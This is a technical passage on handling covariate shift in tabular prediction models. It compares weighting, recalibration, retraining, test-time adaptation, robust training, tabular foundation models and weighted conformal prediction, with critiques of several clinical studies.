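Zhang and colleagues created their shifts artificially. They set aside 30% of each dataset for testing and sampled rows from that portion with replacement, choosing some kinds of row more often than others. The relationship between features and labels therefore stayed the same, and the target data contained no kind of row missing from the original data, two conditions that rarely both hold for deployed models.

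These conditions favour weighting, so its small effect on XGBoost suggests it will help little in deployment, at least for similar models and moderate shifts. A large gain would have been weaker evidence about deployment, because it could disappear if p(y|x) changed or overlap failed. The concrete dataset has only 1,030 rows, which leaves about 309 for testing. Drawing some of those rows repeatedly adds no information, and two datasets are too few to represent hospital or lending records.

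TabPFN's low error does not show that it is especially robust to covariate shift, because the comparison does not include errors on unshifted test data. TabPFN may predict these two datasets better with or without a shift. On real shifts from WhyShift and TableShift, the same version of TabPFN was less accurate than XGBoost.

A split by date, as in the drug-discovery study, is closer to deployment but mixes covariate shift with any change in the relationship between features and labels. A team with several years of records needs to test weighting under that mixture. It can choose a past date, estimate the weights from the features of the following months, train weighted and unweighted models on the records up to that date, and compare the models on the labels that have since arrived. Repeating this for several dates would show whether weighting has helped with the kinds of change that occur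 in the team's own data.

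## Retraining and adapting the model by other means

A team can use the same test on past dates to compare weighting with other responses. It can leave the model alone, recalibrate it, retrain it on recent rows, or train it on old and new rows together. It can also adapt the model to unlabelled target rows, or train it in advance to handle many possible mixes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (2025) reviews most of these kinds of correction for medical models. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* argues that hospitals should coordinate preventive and reactive maintenance.

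### Using new labels

| Response | New labels needed | Delay | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | None, apart from a sample to check performance | None | Harm continues if the shift was harmful |
| Recalibrate | Few | Time for outcomes to occur | Patients with the same score may still have different risks |
| Retrain on recent rows | Many | Time for outcomes to occur and enough rows to accumulate | The new model fits noise |
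| Pool old and new rows | Fewer than retraining on recent rows alone | Time for outcomes to occur | The old label relationship dominates |

Leaving the model alone is the best choice when its probabilities are still right, even if its AUROC has fallen because the mix of patients changed. It is also the best choice while a pipeline fault is unrepaired, since retraining would fit the model to the faulty data.

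Recalibration keeps the model and changes only how its scores translate into probabilities. A common version fits two numbers, a and b, in

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

As long as b is positive, the order of the patients stays the same, and so does AUROC. In the earlier example, the observed rate among patients with a score of 30% rose to 42%. With 100 labelled target patients at that score, the observed rate has a standard error of 4.9 points, precise enough to correct an error of 12 points. But these patients belong to two groups with risks of 10% and 50%. Recalibration gives both groups a score of 42%, so the error grows from 20 to 32 points for the low-risk fifth and shrinks from 20 to 8 points for the rest. Retraining could separate the groups if a recorded feature distinguishes them. If p(y|x) has not changed, weighting the source rows gives the same 42% without new labels,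 as in PAPE.

Whether to use recent rows alone or pool them with older ones depends on how much p(y|x) has changed. Suppose a group's risk has risen from 30% to 40%, and the team has labels for 1,000 old patients and 100 new ones. The new patients alone give an estimate with a standard error of 4.9 points. Pooling all 1,100 gives 30.9% on average, which is 9.1 points too low. If the risk had stayed at 30%, the standard error would be 1.4 points with pooling and 4.6 with the new patients alone. With these sample sizes, pooling is more accurate when the risk has changed by less than about 5 points.

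*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr et al., 2024) compared these choices on ten real and eight synthetic datasets that change over time. The table shows AUROC on later periods for two boosted-tree models.

| Datasets and model | All periods, with the date | All periods, without the date | Latest period only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, CatBoost | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.752 |
| Real, LightGBM | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.706 |
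| Synthetic, CatBoost | 0.730 | 0.613 | 0.684 |
| Synthetic, LightGBM | 0.687 | 0.617 | 0.662 |

On the real data, discarding the older periods worsened the score by 0.04 to 0.07. On the synthetic data, where the shifts were stronger, training on only the latest period worked better than training on all periods without dates. Training on all periods with the date as a feature worked best, because the trees could learn how the relationship between the features and the target had changed. All of these datasets were small, so the latest period may have held few rows. A lender with a million applications a month would lose much less by discarding old ones.

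### Updating a model at seven hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues simulated monitoring and updating a model with the records of 143,049 patients from general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals. Every 24 hours, a neural network used 91 features to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019 and 2020.

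Their monitor used MMD to compare the model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for source patients. They ran it daily on a 14-day window from March 2019 to August 2020. Updates triggered by an alarm worked better than updates at fixed intervals. The best results came from updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data, with a significance threshold of 0.01 and 1,000 admissions per test. Longer training periods led to overfitting and to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from earlier data.

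The study, published in JAMA Network Open, reports that updating raised AUROC by 0.44 over the unchanged model during the COVID-19 pandemic. If that figure is correct, the unchanged model scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the study's AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for several groups of diagnoses, or with its finding of no overall data shift for the pandemic. The researchers also appear to have tuned the update settings on the same 18 months of data they used to measure the gain. The study therefore provides weaker evidence for the size of the gain than for its existence.

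The results for moving between hospitals are more plausible. Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did not work at academic ones. Training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by 0.04 at both types. Community hospitals gained slightly more (0.05) from a model trained only on community hospitals. Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on increasing amounts of community data made its predictions for academic hospitals steadily worse. More data helped only when it resembled the data from the hospital where the model would be used.

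Several of these shifts were probably not pure covariate shifts. When one hospital changed how many BNP and D-dimer tests it ran (used to check for heart failure and blood clots), AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. A change in testing habits can alter p(y|x), as in clinical presence shift. Academic and community hospitals may also differ in ways that aren't recorded.

The 60-day training window was possible because every outcome was known within two weeks. A team predicting readmission within 90 days would have no complete outcomes from the last 60 days. Frequent updates also risk training the model on the effects of its own alerts, as in the example of the weekly calls. Subasri and colleagues add that regulators have not clearly defined which parts of an authorised clinical model may change.

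### Adapting to unlabelled rows

Test-time adaptation changes a model using only the unlabelled rows that arrive in deployment. Many methods adjust the model's parameters to reduce the entropy of its predictions,

−Σ p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. Low entropy means a confident prediction. This makes sense for photographs, where the right answer is usually almost certain. But for a patient whose true risk is 30%, the correct prediction has an entropy of 0.61 and a prediction of 0% has an entropy of zero. Reducing entropy can therefore turn a correct probability into a wrong one.

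Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Test-time Adaptation for Tabular Data*, give three more reasons why methods built for images transfer poorly to tables. First, some of these methods compare predictions for altered copies of the same input. Rotating a photo of a cat doesn't change its correct label, but altering a patient's laboratory values may change the patient's risk. On a diabetes dataset, a neural network scored 60.8 without adaptation. CoTTA, which relies on altered copies, scored 60.5 with weak noise and 54.7 with strong noise. Second, the features and the share of each label often both change in tabular data. Third, the best learning rate varies between datasets and models.

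Their own method, FTAT, processes target rows in batches and has three parts. The first estimates the share of each label in the target. It averages the model's confident predictions, corrects that average for the model's tendency to confuse classes, and smooths the result over successive batches. It then multiplies each prediction by

estimated target share of the label / source share of the label

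and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The second part selects which rows to learn from. For each row, FTAT finds the neighbours in the batch that are closer than the average distance between two rows. These neighbours replace the altered copies that image methods use. If the row's prediction differs too much from the average prediction for its neighbours, FTAT ignores the row. Otherwise, the row's weight is the gap between its highest and lowest class probabilities, so in a two-class problem a prediction of 90% has a weight of 0.8 and a prediction of 55% has a weight of 0.1. The model then takes a training step to reduce the weighted entropy.

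The third part avoids having to choose a single learning rate. FTAT runs several copies of the model with different learning rates and averages their predictions, giving more weight to copies with a lower loss on the current batch.

The correction in the first part is right for label shift but wrong for pure covariate shift. When more patients with a raised blood marker came to the clinic, the share with the disease rose from 20% to 35%, but the risk for a patient with a raised marker stayed at 50%. Even with a perfect estimate of the new share, FTAT would multiply that patient's 50% probability of disease by 0.35/0.20 and the 50% probability of no disease by 0.65/0.80. After rescaling the results to sum to 100%, the predicted risk would be 68%.

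The evaluation covered six datasets from TableShift, and the table shows average results for three types of neural network. Balanced accuracy is the average of each class's accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with FTAT | Balanced accuracy before | Balanced accuracy with FTAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.5% | 66.8% | 64.6% | 65.0% |
| TabTransformer | 60.9% | 66.1% | 63.1% | 64.4% |
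| FT-Transformer | 59.7% | 64.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

FTAT did better than the six image methods in the comparison, several of which made the networks worse. But balanced accuracy hardly rose, which suggests that FTAT mostly made the networks predict the more common label more often. When tested on two of the datasets without its label-share correction, FTAT improved results only marginally. The method requires a network that can be trained by gradient descent, so it does not apply to boosted trees, which the comparison did not include.

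### Training for the worst mix

Distributionally robust training needs no target rows at all. Instead of minimising the average loss on the source, it looks for the model f that minimises the highest average loss over a chosen set of distributions Q:

min over f of max over Q of E_Q[ ℓ(f(x), y) ].

If Q can be any mix of a few known groups, the worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so training concentrates on that group. Suppose one model errs on 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and a second errs on 15% and 20%. Robust training picks the second. At the source mix of 90% A and 10% B, the second model has an error rate of 15.5%, compared with 12% for the first. At a 50/50 mix, the second has an error rate of 17.5%, compared with 20% for the first. The second model has the lower overall error rate only if group B makes up more than a third of the patients.

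*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) applies this idea to TabPFN version 3. That model computes the probability of a class as the share of its attention that goes to context rows with that label. The paper's method, DR-TFM, retrains only a small network of 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model) that rescales the features used to direct this attention. One version clusters the training rows within each class and treats the clusters as groups. The other builds several subsets of the training rows and guards against different mixtures of the predictions made from them.

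In a simulation, two small groups each made up 5% of the training rows. For a typical test row from one of these groups, only 23% of TabPFN's attention went to context rows from the same group. After robust training, the figure was 56%.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy when the researchers trained on income data from one US state and tested on another.

| Training state and test state | TabPFN | DR-TFM, clusters | DR-TFM, subsets |
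|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona to Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| Massachusetts to Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% | 70.5% |
| Michigan to Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% | 71.4% |

Worst-group accuracy also fell when both training and testing used Massachusetts data, from 77.0% to 70.9% or 72.8%. TabPFN already did fairly well on the worst groups in the two settings that used Massachusetts for training, which left less room for robust training to improve accuracy. A team should check its current model's accuracy on each group before adopting a robustly trained one.

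These are not pure covariate shifts, because each group combines a personal attribute with a label. If the attribute is sex, women with high incomes and women with low incomes are separate groups, and changing their relative sizes changes the probability of a high income among women. Low accuracy for people with the rarer label also does not prove that a model's probabilities are wrong, since a correct risk of 30% still produces a "no" at a threshold of 50%. Some of the gain may therefore come from predicting the rarer label more often.

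### Foundation models and their pretraining

Retraining a tabular foundation model usually means replacing the labelled rows in its context, which takes little computation. How well the model handles a shift without new labels depends partly on its pretraining. Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers normally draw the context rows and the query rows, whose labels the model must predict, from the same synthetic process. The model is therefore rarely trained on query rows that differ systematically from its context.

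In theory, this need not matter under covariate shift. A PFN approximates the Bayesian prediction

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ,

where D is the labelled context and θ describes a possible label relationship. Nothing in this formula depends on how common x is in the target. An exact Bayesian prediction would therefore need no importance weights, for much the same reason that a correctly specified model needs none. A trained network only approximates the formula, however, and it may do so poorly for kinds of rows that were rare in its pretraining.

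Drift-Resilient TabPFN changes the pretraining to include shifts over time. Helli and colleagues generated about 31 million synthetic datasets from causal models, in which each variable depends on others through weighted links. For each dataset, a second causal model takes time as its input and determines how a few of these weights change. The resulting shifts can affect p(x), p(y|x) or both. TabPFN receives the time period of each row and learns to extrapolate the changes in its context to later periods.

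On synthetic test data, the model's AUROC was 0.844, compared with 0.749 for the strongest alternative. On the ten real datasets, it was only 0.822 compared with 0.820. Calibration improved more clearly, with the average calibration error falling from 0.083 to 0.062. On real data from the same periods as the training rows, the model was slightly worse than ordinary TabPFN (0.887 compared with 0.894).

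Nguyen and colleagues tested Drift-Resilient TabPFN on the 14 datasets they used for CALD, but it did not close the gap between source and target performance. They report an average change of −1.4 points on the shifted data and −2.2 points for the harmful shifts, all of which remained harmful. However, this was not a fair test of the model's intended use. The three datasets on which they say it did clearly worse contain encoded images, and many of the 14 shifts are between places or groups of people, so they have no trend over time for the model to extrapolate.

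*TAFFY* also uses shifts in pretraining. Half of its synthetic tasks combine rows from up to four related environments, which can differ by covariate shift, label shift, a change in p(x|y), or a change in how one feature depends on others. The model is not told which environment a row comes from. Adding these mixed tasks improved its average rank on a standard set of classification datasets from 2.40 to 2.17. However, the context and query rows of each task contain the same mixture of environments, so the model is not trained on changes in the mixture between context and query. The tests used standard benchmarks, so they do not show whether TAFFY handles shift after deployment any better.

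### Benchmarks with shifted tables

TableShift (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023) was an early large test of these methods, covering 19 types of model and 15 classification tasks. According to Helli and colleagues, its main result was that methods designed for distribution shift did not consistently beat boosted trees. Some slightly narrowed the gap between source and target performance, but they also lowered source performance. These results predate today's foundation models.

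In July 2026, *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* tested nine such models, including TabPFN 3 and TabICL 2, on three TableShift datasets. AUROC dropped by 0.003 to 0.060, and the table shows where the drops were largest.

| Dataset | Label | Difference between source and target | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Whether a person votes | Southern US states held out as the target | Smallest |
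| HELOC | Whether a borrower repays a home equity loan | Share of each label | Moderate |
| Childhood Lead | Whether a child has a raised blood lead level | Household poverty | Largest |

The study classifies the shift in HELOC as label shift. The other two datasets may combine covariate shift and concept shift, because regions and income groups can differ in voting rules, housing and other factors missing from the table. The study did not separate these two kinds of shift. Models with a higher AUROC on the source generally had a higher AUROC on the target, as TableShift had found for older models. Source performance is therefore a useful guide for choosing a model, at least on these datasets.

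Its comparison of pretraining data is less reliable. It groups TabFM with models pretrained on real tables but describes it as trained on synthetic ones. It has no results for TabFM and LimiX on the voting data, because 37,548 training rows with 380 features required too much memory and computing time. The comparison did not include boosted trees, so the drops do not show whether foundation models are more or less robust than trees.

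*Beyond IID* selected 142 datasets from 1,128 candidates for its benchmark, BeyondArena, and compared 11 models on them. It split the rows at random, by date, or by group, such as customer or hospital, depending on how people would use the predictions. BeyondArena has more datasets with date splits than TabReD does. The choice of split made a large difference on two grouped datasets, where the model rankings from random splits had correlations of only 0.49 and 0.60 with those from grouped splits.

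Across all datasets split by date, foundation models trailed tuned boosted trees and neural networks. Most of this gap was due to dataset size. Foundation models did worse on large tables, and 57% of the date-split datasets had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. Below that size, foundation models were competitive on date splits. In an analysis that accounted for several dataset properties at once, only having more than 100,000 training rows and having a grouped split predicted a worse rank for the best foundation model.

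The weakness on grouped data matters to a team moving a model to a new hospital, but the benchmark may exaggerate it. TabPFN 2.6 improved substantially on grouped data when the researchers turned off their standard preparation of the group column. The foundation models also ran without tuning, while the other models had 25 configurations each and could combine the best of them. However, several of the researchers work at Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, so they had no obvious reason to make foundation models look worse.

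Neither date splits nor grouped splits isolate covariate shift, since p(y|x) may also change. BeyondArena ranks models on the same test rows, so a model can rank first and still have lost a lot of accuracy. To measure that loss, a team would also have to score the same model on held-out source rows.

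## Prediction sets under covariate shift

Even a well-corrected model makes wrong predictions, so a team may want to know how uncertain each prediction is. A prediction set replaces the single prediction with several possible labels, such as "survives" and "dies", or with an interval, such as 2 to 8 days in hospital. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, works with any model and makes these sets large enough to contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

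### A threshold from held-out rows

The simplest version needs labelled source rows that the developers kept out of training. These are called calibration rows, although the method doesn't require calibrated probabilities. The analyst gives each row a score that is high when the model was badly wrong. The score can be the absolute error |y − f(x)| for a numeric target, or 1 minus the predicted probability of the true class for a class label.

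With n scores and a target coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The prediction set for a new row contains every label whose score is at most the threshold. With 99 calibration rows and a 90% target, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 3 days and the model predicts a stay of 5 days, the interval runs from 2 to 8 days. For a mortality model with a threshold of 0.8, the set includes every label with a predicted probability of at least 20%. A patient with a 30% risk of death gets both labels, and a patient with a 5% risk gets only "survives".

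If the new row comes from the same distribution as the calibration rows, its score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 possible ranks, so the chance that it is among the k lowest is k/(n + 1), here 90/100. This holds for any relationship between the features and the label, and however poor the model is, though a poor model produces large prediction sets.

The argument about ranks fails under covariate shift. Suppose the intervals contain the true label for 92% of patients in group A and 72% of those in group B. In the source, which is 90% A, coverage is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%. In a target that is half A and half B, it is 82%. The threshold is too low for the target because most of the scores came from group A, which has smaller errors. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the problem with a similar pair of groups.

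### Weighting the scores

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restored the coverage by giving each calibration score its importance weight. The new row also gets a weight, w(x). Its score is unknown, so they place it at infinity. Calibration row i then has the share

w(x_i) / (Σ w(x_j) + w(x))

of the total weight, and the new row has the share w(x) / (Σ w(x_j) + w(x)). The threshold is the lowest score at which the cumulative share reaches 1 − α.

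Suppose emergency admissions make up a third of source patients and two thirds of target patients. Emergency patients then have a weight of 2 and planned admissions a weight of 0.5. The table shows cumulative shares for five calibration patients.

| Error (days) | Admission | No weights | New patient planned | New patient emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planned | 17% | 8% | 7% |
| 2 | Planned | 33% | 17% | 13% |
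| 3 | Planned | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 4 | Emergency | 67% | 58% | 47% |
| 6 | Emergency | 83% | 92% | 73% |
| Infinite | New patient | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For 60% coverage, the unweighted threshold is 4 days, and the weighted threshold is 6 days for both planned and emergency admissions. For 80% coverage, the weighted threshold is still 6 days for a planned admission, but it is infinite for an emergency because two emergency patients are too few to support a finite one. The emergency patient's interval therefore contains every possible length of stay.

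Leaving out the new row's weight would make the prediction sets too small even without a shift. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives the example of ten equally weighted scores and a 90% target. The threshold would be the ninth-smallest score, and coverage would be only 9/11, or about 82%.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, resampled to shift two of the five features. The target coverage was 90%. Unweighted intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted rows on average, while weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. The test was favourable to the estimated weights because the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes.

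### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee requires the true weights (up to a constant factor), overlap and an unchanged p(y|x). It promises only average coverage, in two senses.

The coverage guarantee averages over the calibration samples the team might have drawn. Pournaderi (2026) points out in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that even without a shift, the deployed sets' coverage is below target for about half of those samples. With 1,000 calibration rows and a 90% target, coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points across samples. With the running example's weights of 0.556 and 5, the standard deviation rises to about 1.6 points if the scores are unrelated to the weights, and further if most of the misses are in group B.

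A team can guard against this by setting a higher coverage target. Under Pournaderi's bound, to be 95% confident that the deployed sets cover at least 90% of outcomes, the team needs a target of about 92.4% without a shift and 95.3% with the running example's weights.

The guarantee also averages over target patients, so high coverage in one group can hide low coverage in another. Weighting restores average coverage, but *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) notes that it does not ensure good coverage for particular kinds of row. The problem also exists without shift. In a test on 61,538 inpatient records, *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (2026) divided patients into fifths by the model's uncertainty. With a 95% target, standard conformal intervals covered at least 96.2%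 of patients in four of the fifths but only 81.7% in the most uncertain one.

Coverage can differ even more between outcomes. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) built unweighted prediction sets for death in intensive care, with separate thresholds for patients with and without a certain measurement. With XGBoost, the sets covered 89.5% of patients overall but only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so sets that almost never include death can still come close to a 90% target. Setting thresholds by both predicted risk and outcome raised coverage among patients who died to 90.8%, but the sets for 63.7% of patients then included both death and survival.

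### Estimated weights and small samples

*Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) explains that, with estimated weights, coverage holds for the population those weights represent. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage by the total variation distance between that population and the real target, which is the share of one that would have to change to match the other. If an analyst gives group B a weight of 3 instead of the correct 5, the weighted source is 37.5% B instead of 50%. The distance is 12.5 points, so coverage could fall from 90% to as low as 77.5%. If coverage differs by 20 points between the groups, the actual loss is 0.125 × 20 = 2.5 points.

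In *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, Wang and Goel (2026) estimate weights with a built-in cap and raise the coverage target to compensate. The main part of the increase is 1 minus the average capped weight. In the running example, a cap of 4.5 lowers the average weight to 0.95, so the target rises from 90% to 95%. A cap of 3 lowers the average to 0.8, which would push the target above 100%, so every set would have to contain all labels.

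When the effective sample size is small, many intervals are infinite even if the weights are exact. An average target row has about 1/(effective sample size + 1) of the total weight. For 95% coverage, a row's interval is infinite when its share of the weight exceeds 5%, which happens for an average row once the effective sample size drops below 19.

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, observed this on seven engineering tables, counting an infinite interval as an abstention. Under moderate shifts, weighted intervals abstained on 76% of rows in a table with an effective sample size of 7, 54% in one with 12 and 26% in one with 38. In the four tables with effective sample sizes above 120, they abstained on at most 1%. On the six tables where the researchers knew the exact weights, the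 abstention rate was 28% with those weights and 26% with estimated weights.

Weighting raised average coverage on those six tables from 91% to 95% and coverage in the worst subgroup from 83% to 92%, although the weighted figures leave out the abstentions.

Repeated measurements can also undermine the guarantee. Lawal and colleagues had several readings from each of many turbofan engines. When they let readings from the same engine appear in both the training and calibration rows, coverage of unweighted intervals on new engines fell from 96% to 90%. Clinical records need to be split by patient for the same reason.

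### Transfers between hospitals

Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, tested weighted sets on 73,718 patients from the eICU database of intensive care admissions in the United States. For each pair of hospitals, they trained a model at one and applied it at the other. They used 70% of the source hospital's patients for training and 30% for calibration, and repeated the split 100 times. Domain classifiers separated the hospitals' patients with a mean AUROC of 0.94.

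The table shows how often average coverage missed the 90% target and how large the prediction sets were. The phenotype task was to predict which of eight conditions a patient had.

| Task | Hospitals | Missed, unweighted | Missed, weighted | Width, unweighted | Width, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 16 | 63% | 5% | 1.31 of 2 labels | 1.64 of 2 labels |
| Phenotype | 7 | 78% | 27% | 4.85 of 8 labels | 6.81 of 8 labels |
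| Remaining length of stay | 15 | 60% | 10% | 7.9 days | 33.97 days |

Weighting also improved coverage across ethnic groups. For mortality, unweighted sets reached 90% coverage in one of six groups, and weighted sets reached it in five. For length of stay, weighted intervals had better coverage but still missed the target.

### Was covariate shift the main cause?

Tuwani and Beam conclude that covariate shift was the main difference between the hospitals. Weighting is designed to correct only covariate shift, so they take its success as a sign that little else had changed. But weighting also made the prediction sets much wider, and a wide enough set contains the label under any kind of shift.

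In the mortality task, sets contained 1.64 labels on average, so about 64% of patients got both labels if no set was empty. Those sets are always correct, so overall coverage reaches 90% when only 72% of the remaining sets are correct. Because 8.4% of the cohort died in hospital, giving every patient a set containing only "survives" would have covered about 92% of them without any model.

The length-of-stay intervals are even weaker evidence. Three quarters of the cohort's intensive care stays lasted less than three days. An interval 34 days wide would still cover most patients at the new hospital even if each stayed twice as long as a similar patient at the old one, which would be a large concept shift.

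Poor overlap probably explains much of the intervals' width. In the earlier example with fifty shifted features, the domain classifier had an AUROC of 0.93 and the effective sample size was 1.1% of the actual size. At that rate, the 300 calibration rows available here from a hospital with 1,000 admissions would count as about three. An average new patient would then receive a quarter of the total weight, far above the 10% at which an interval with a 90% target becomes infinite. Real estimated weights may be less extreme. The main text does not explain how any infinite intervals were counted in the average of 33.97 days.

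Lawal and colleagues provide a direct counterexample to Tuwani and Beam's reasoning. In two of their tests, p(y|x) had changed, in one because engines developed a new type of fault and in the other because air-quality sensors went through their first winter. Weighted intervals with a 95% target still covered 97% and 95% of the rows that received an interval, while the method abstained on 37% and 68% of rows. By Tuwani and Beam's reasoning, both changes would have looked like covariate shifts.

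Weighting does not always widen the sets. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied a pancreatic cancer model to a different cohort. The sets averaged about one label and covered 84.7% of patients with or without weighting, against a target of 95%. Either the weights were poor or something other than the mix of patients had changed.

The best support for Tuwani and Beam's conclusion is that weighting made larger corrections where unweighted coverage was further below target. For mortality and length of stay, unweighted coverage fell 1 to 30 percentage points short of 90%, and weighting raised it to 90% at both extremes. Widening all prediction sets by the same amount would not have corrected both so closely. However, hospitals with very different patients have the most uneven weights, and therefore the widest sets, and they may also differ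 most in p(y|x).

A fairer test would enlarge the unweighted sets in each transfer until their average size matched that of the weighted sets. If the unweighted sets then reached 90% coverage as often as the weighted ones, the larger size of the weighted sets would explain their success. The eICU database has outcomes for every hospital, so researchers could directly compare p(y|x) for similar patients at different hospitals. Tuwani and Beam suggest that concept shift or label shift may explain the poorer phenotype results.

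A hospital without labels can still calculate the size of its patients' prediction sets. If most of the sets would contain both "survives" and "dies", the model is of little use there, whatever the coverage.
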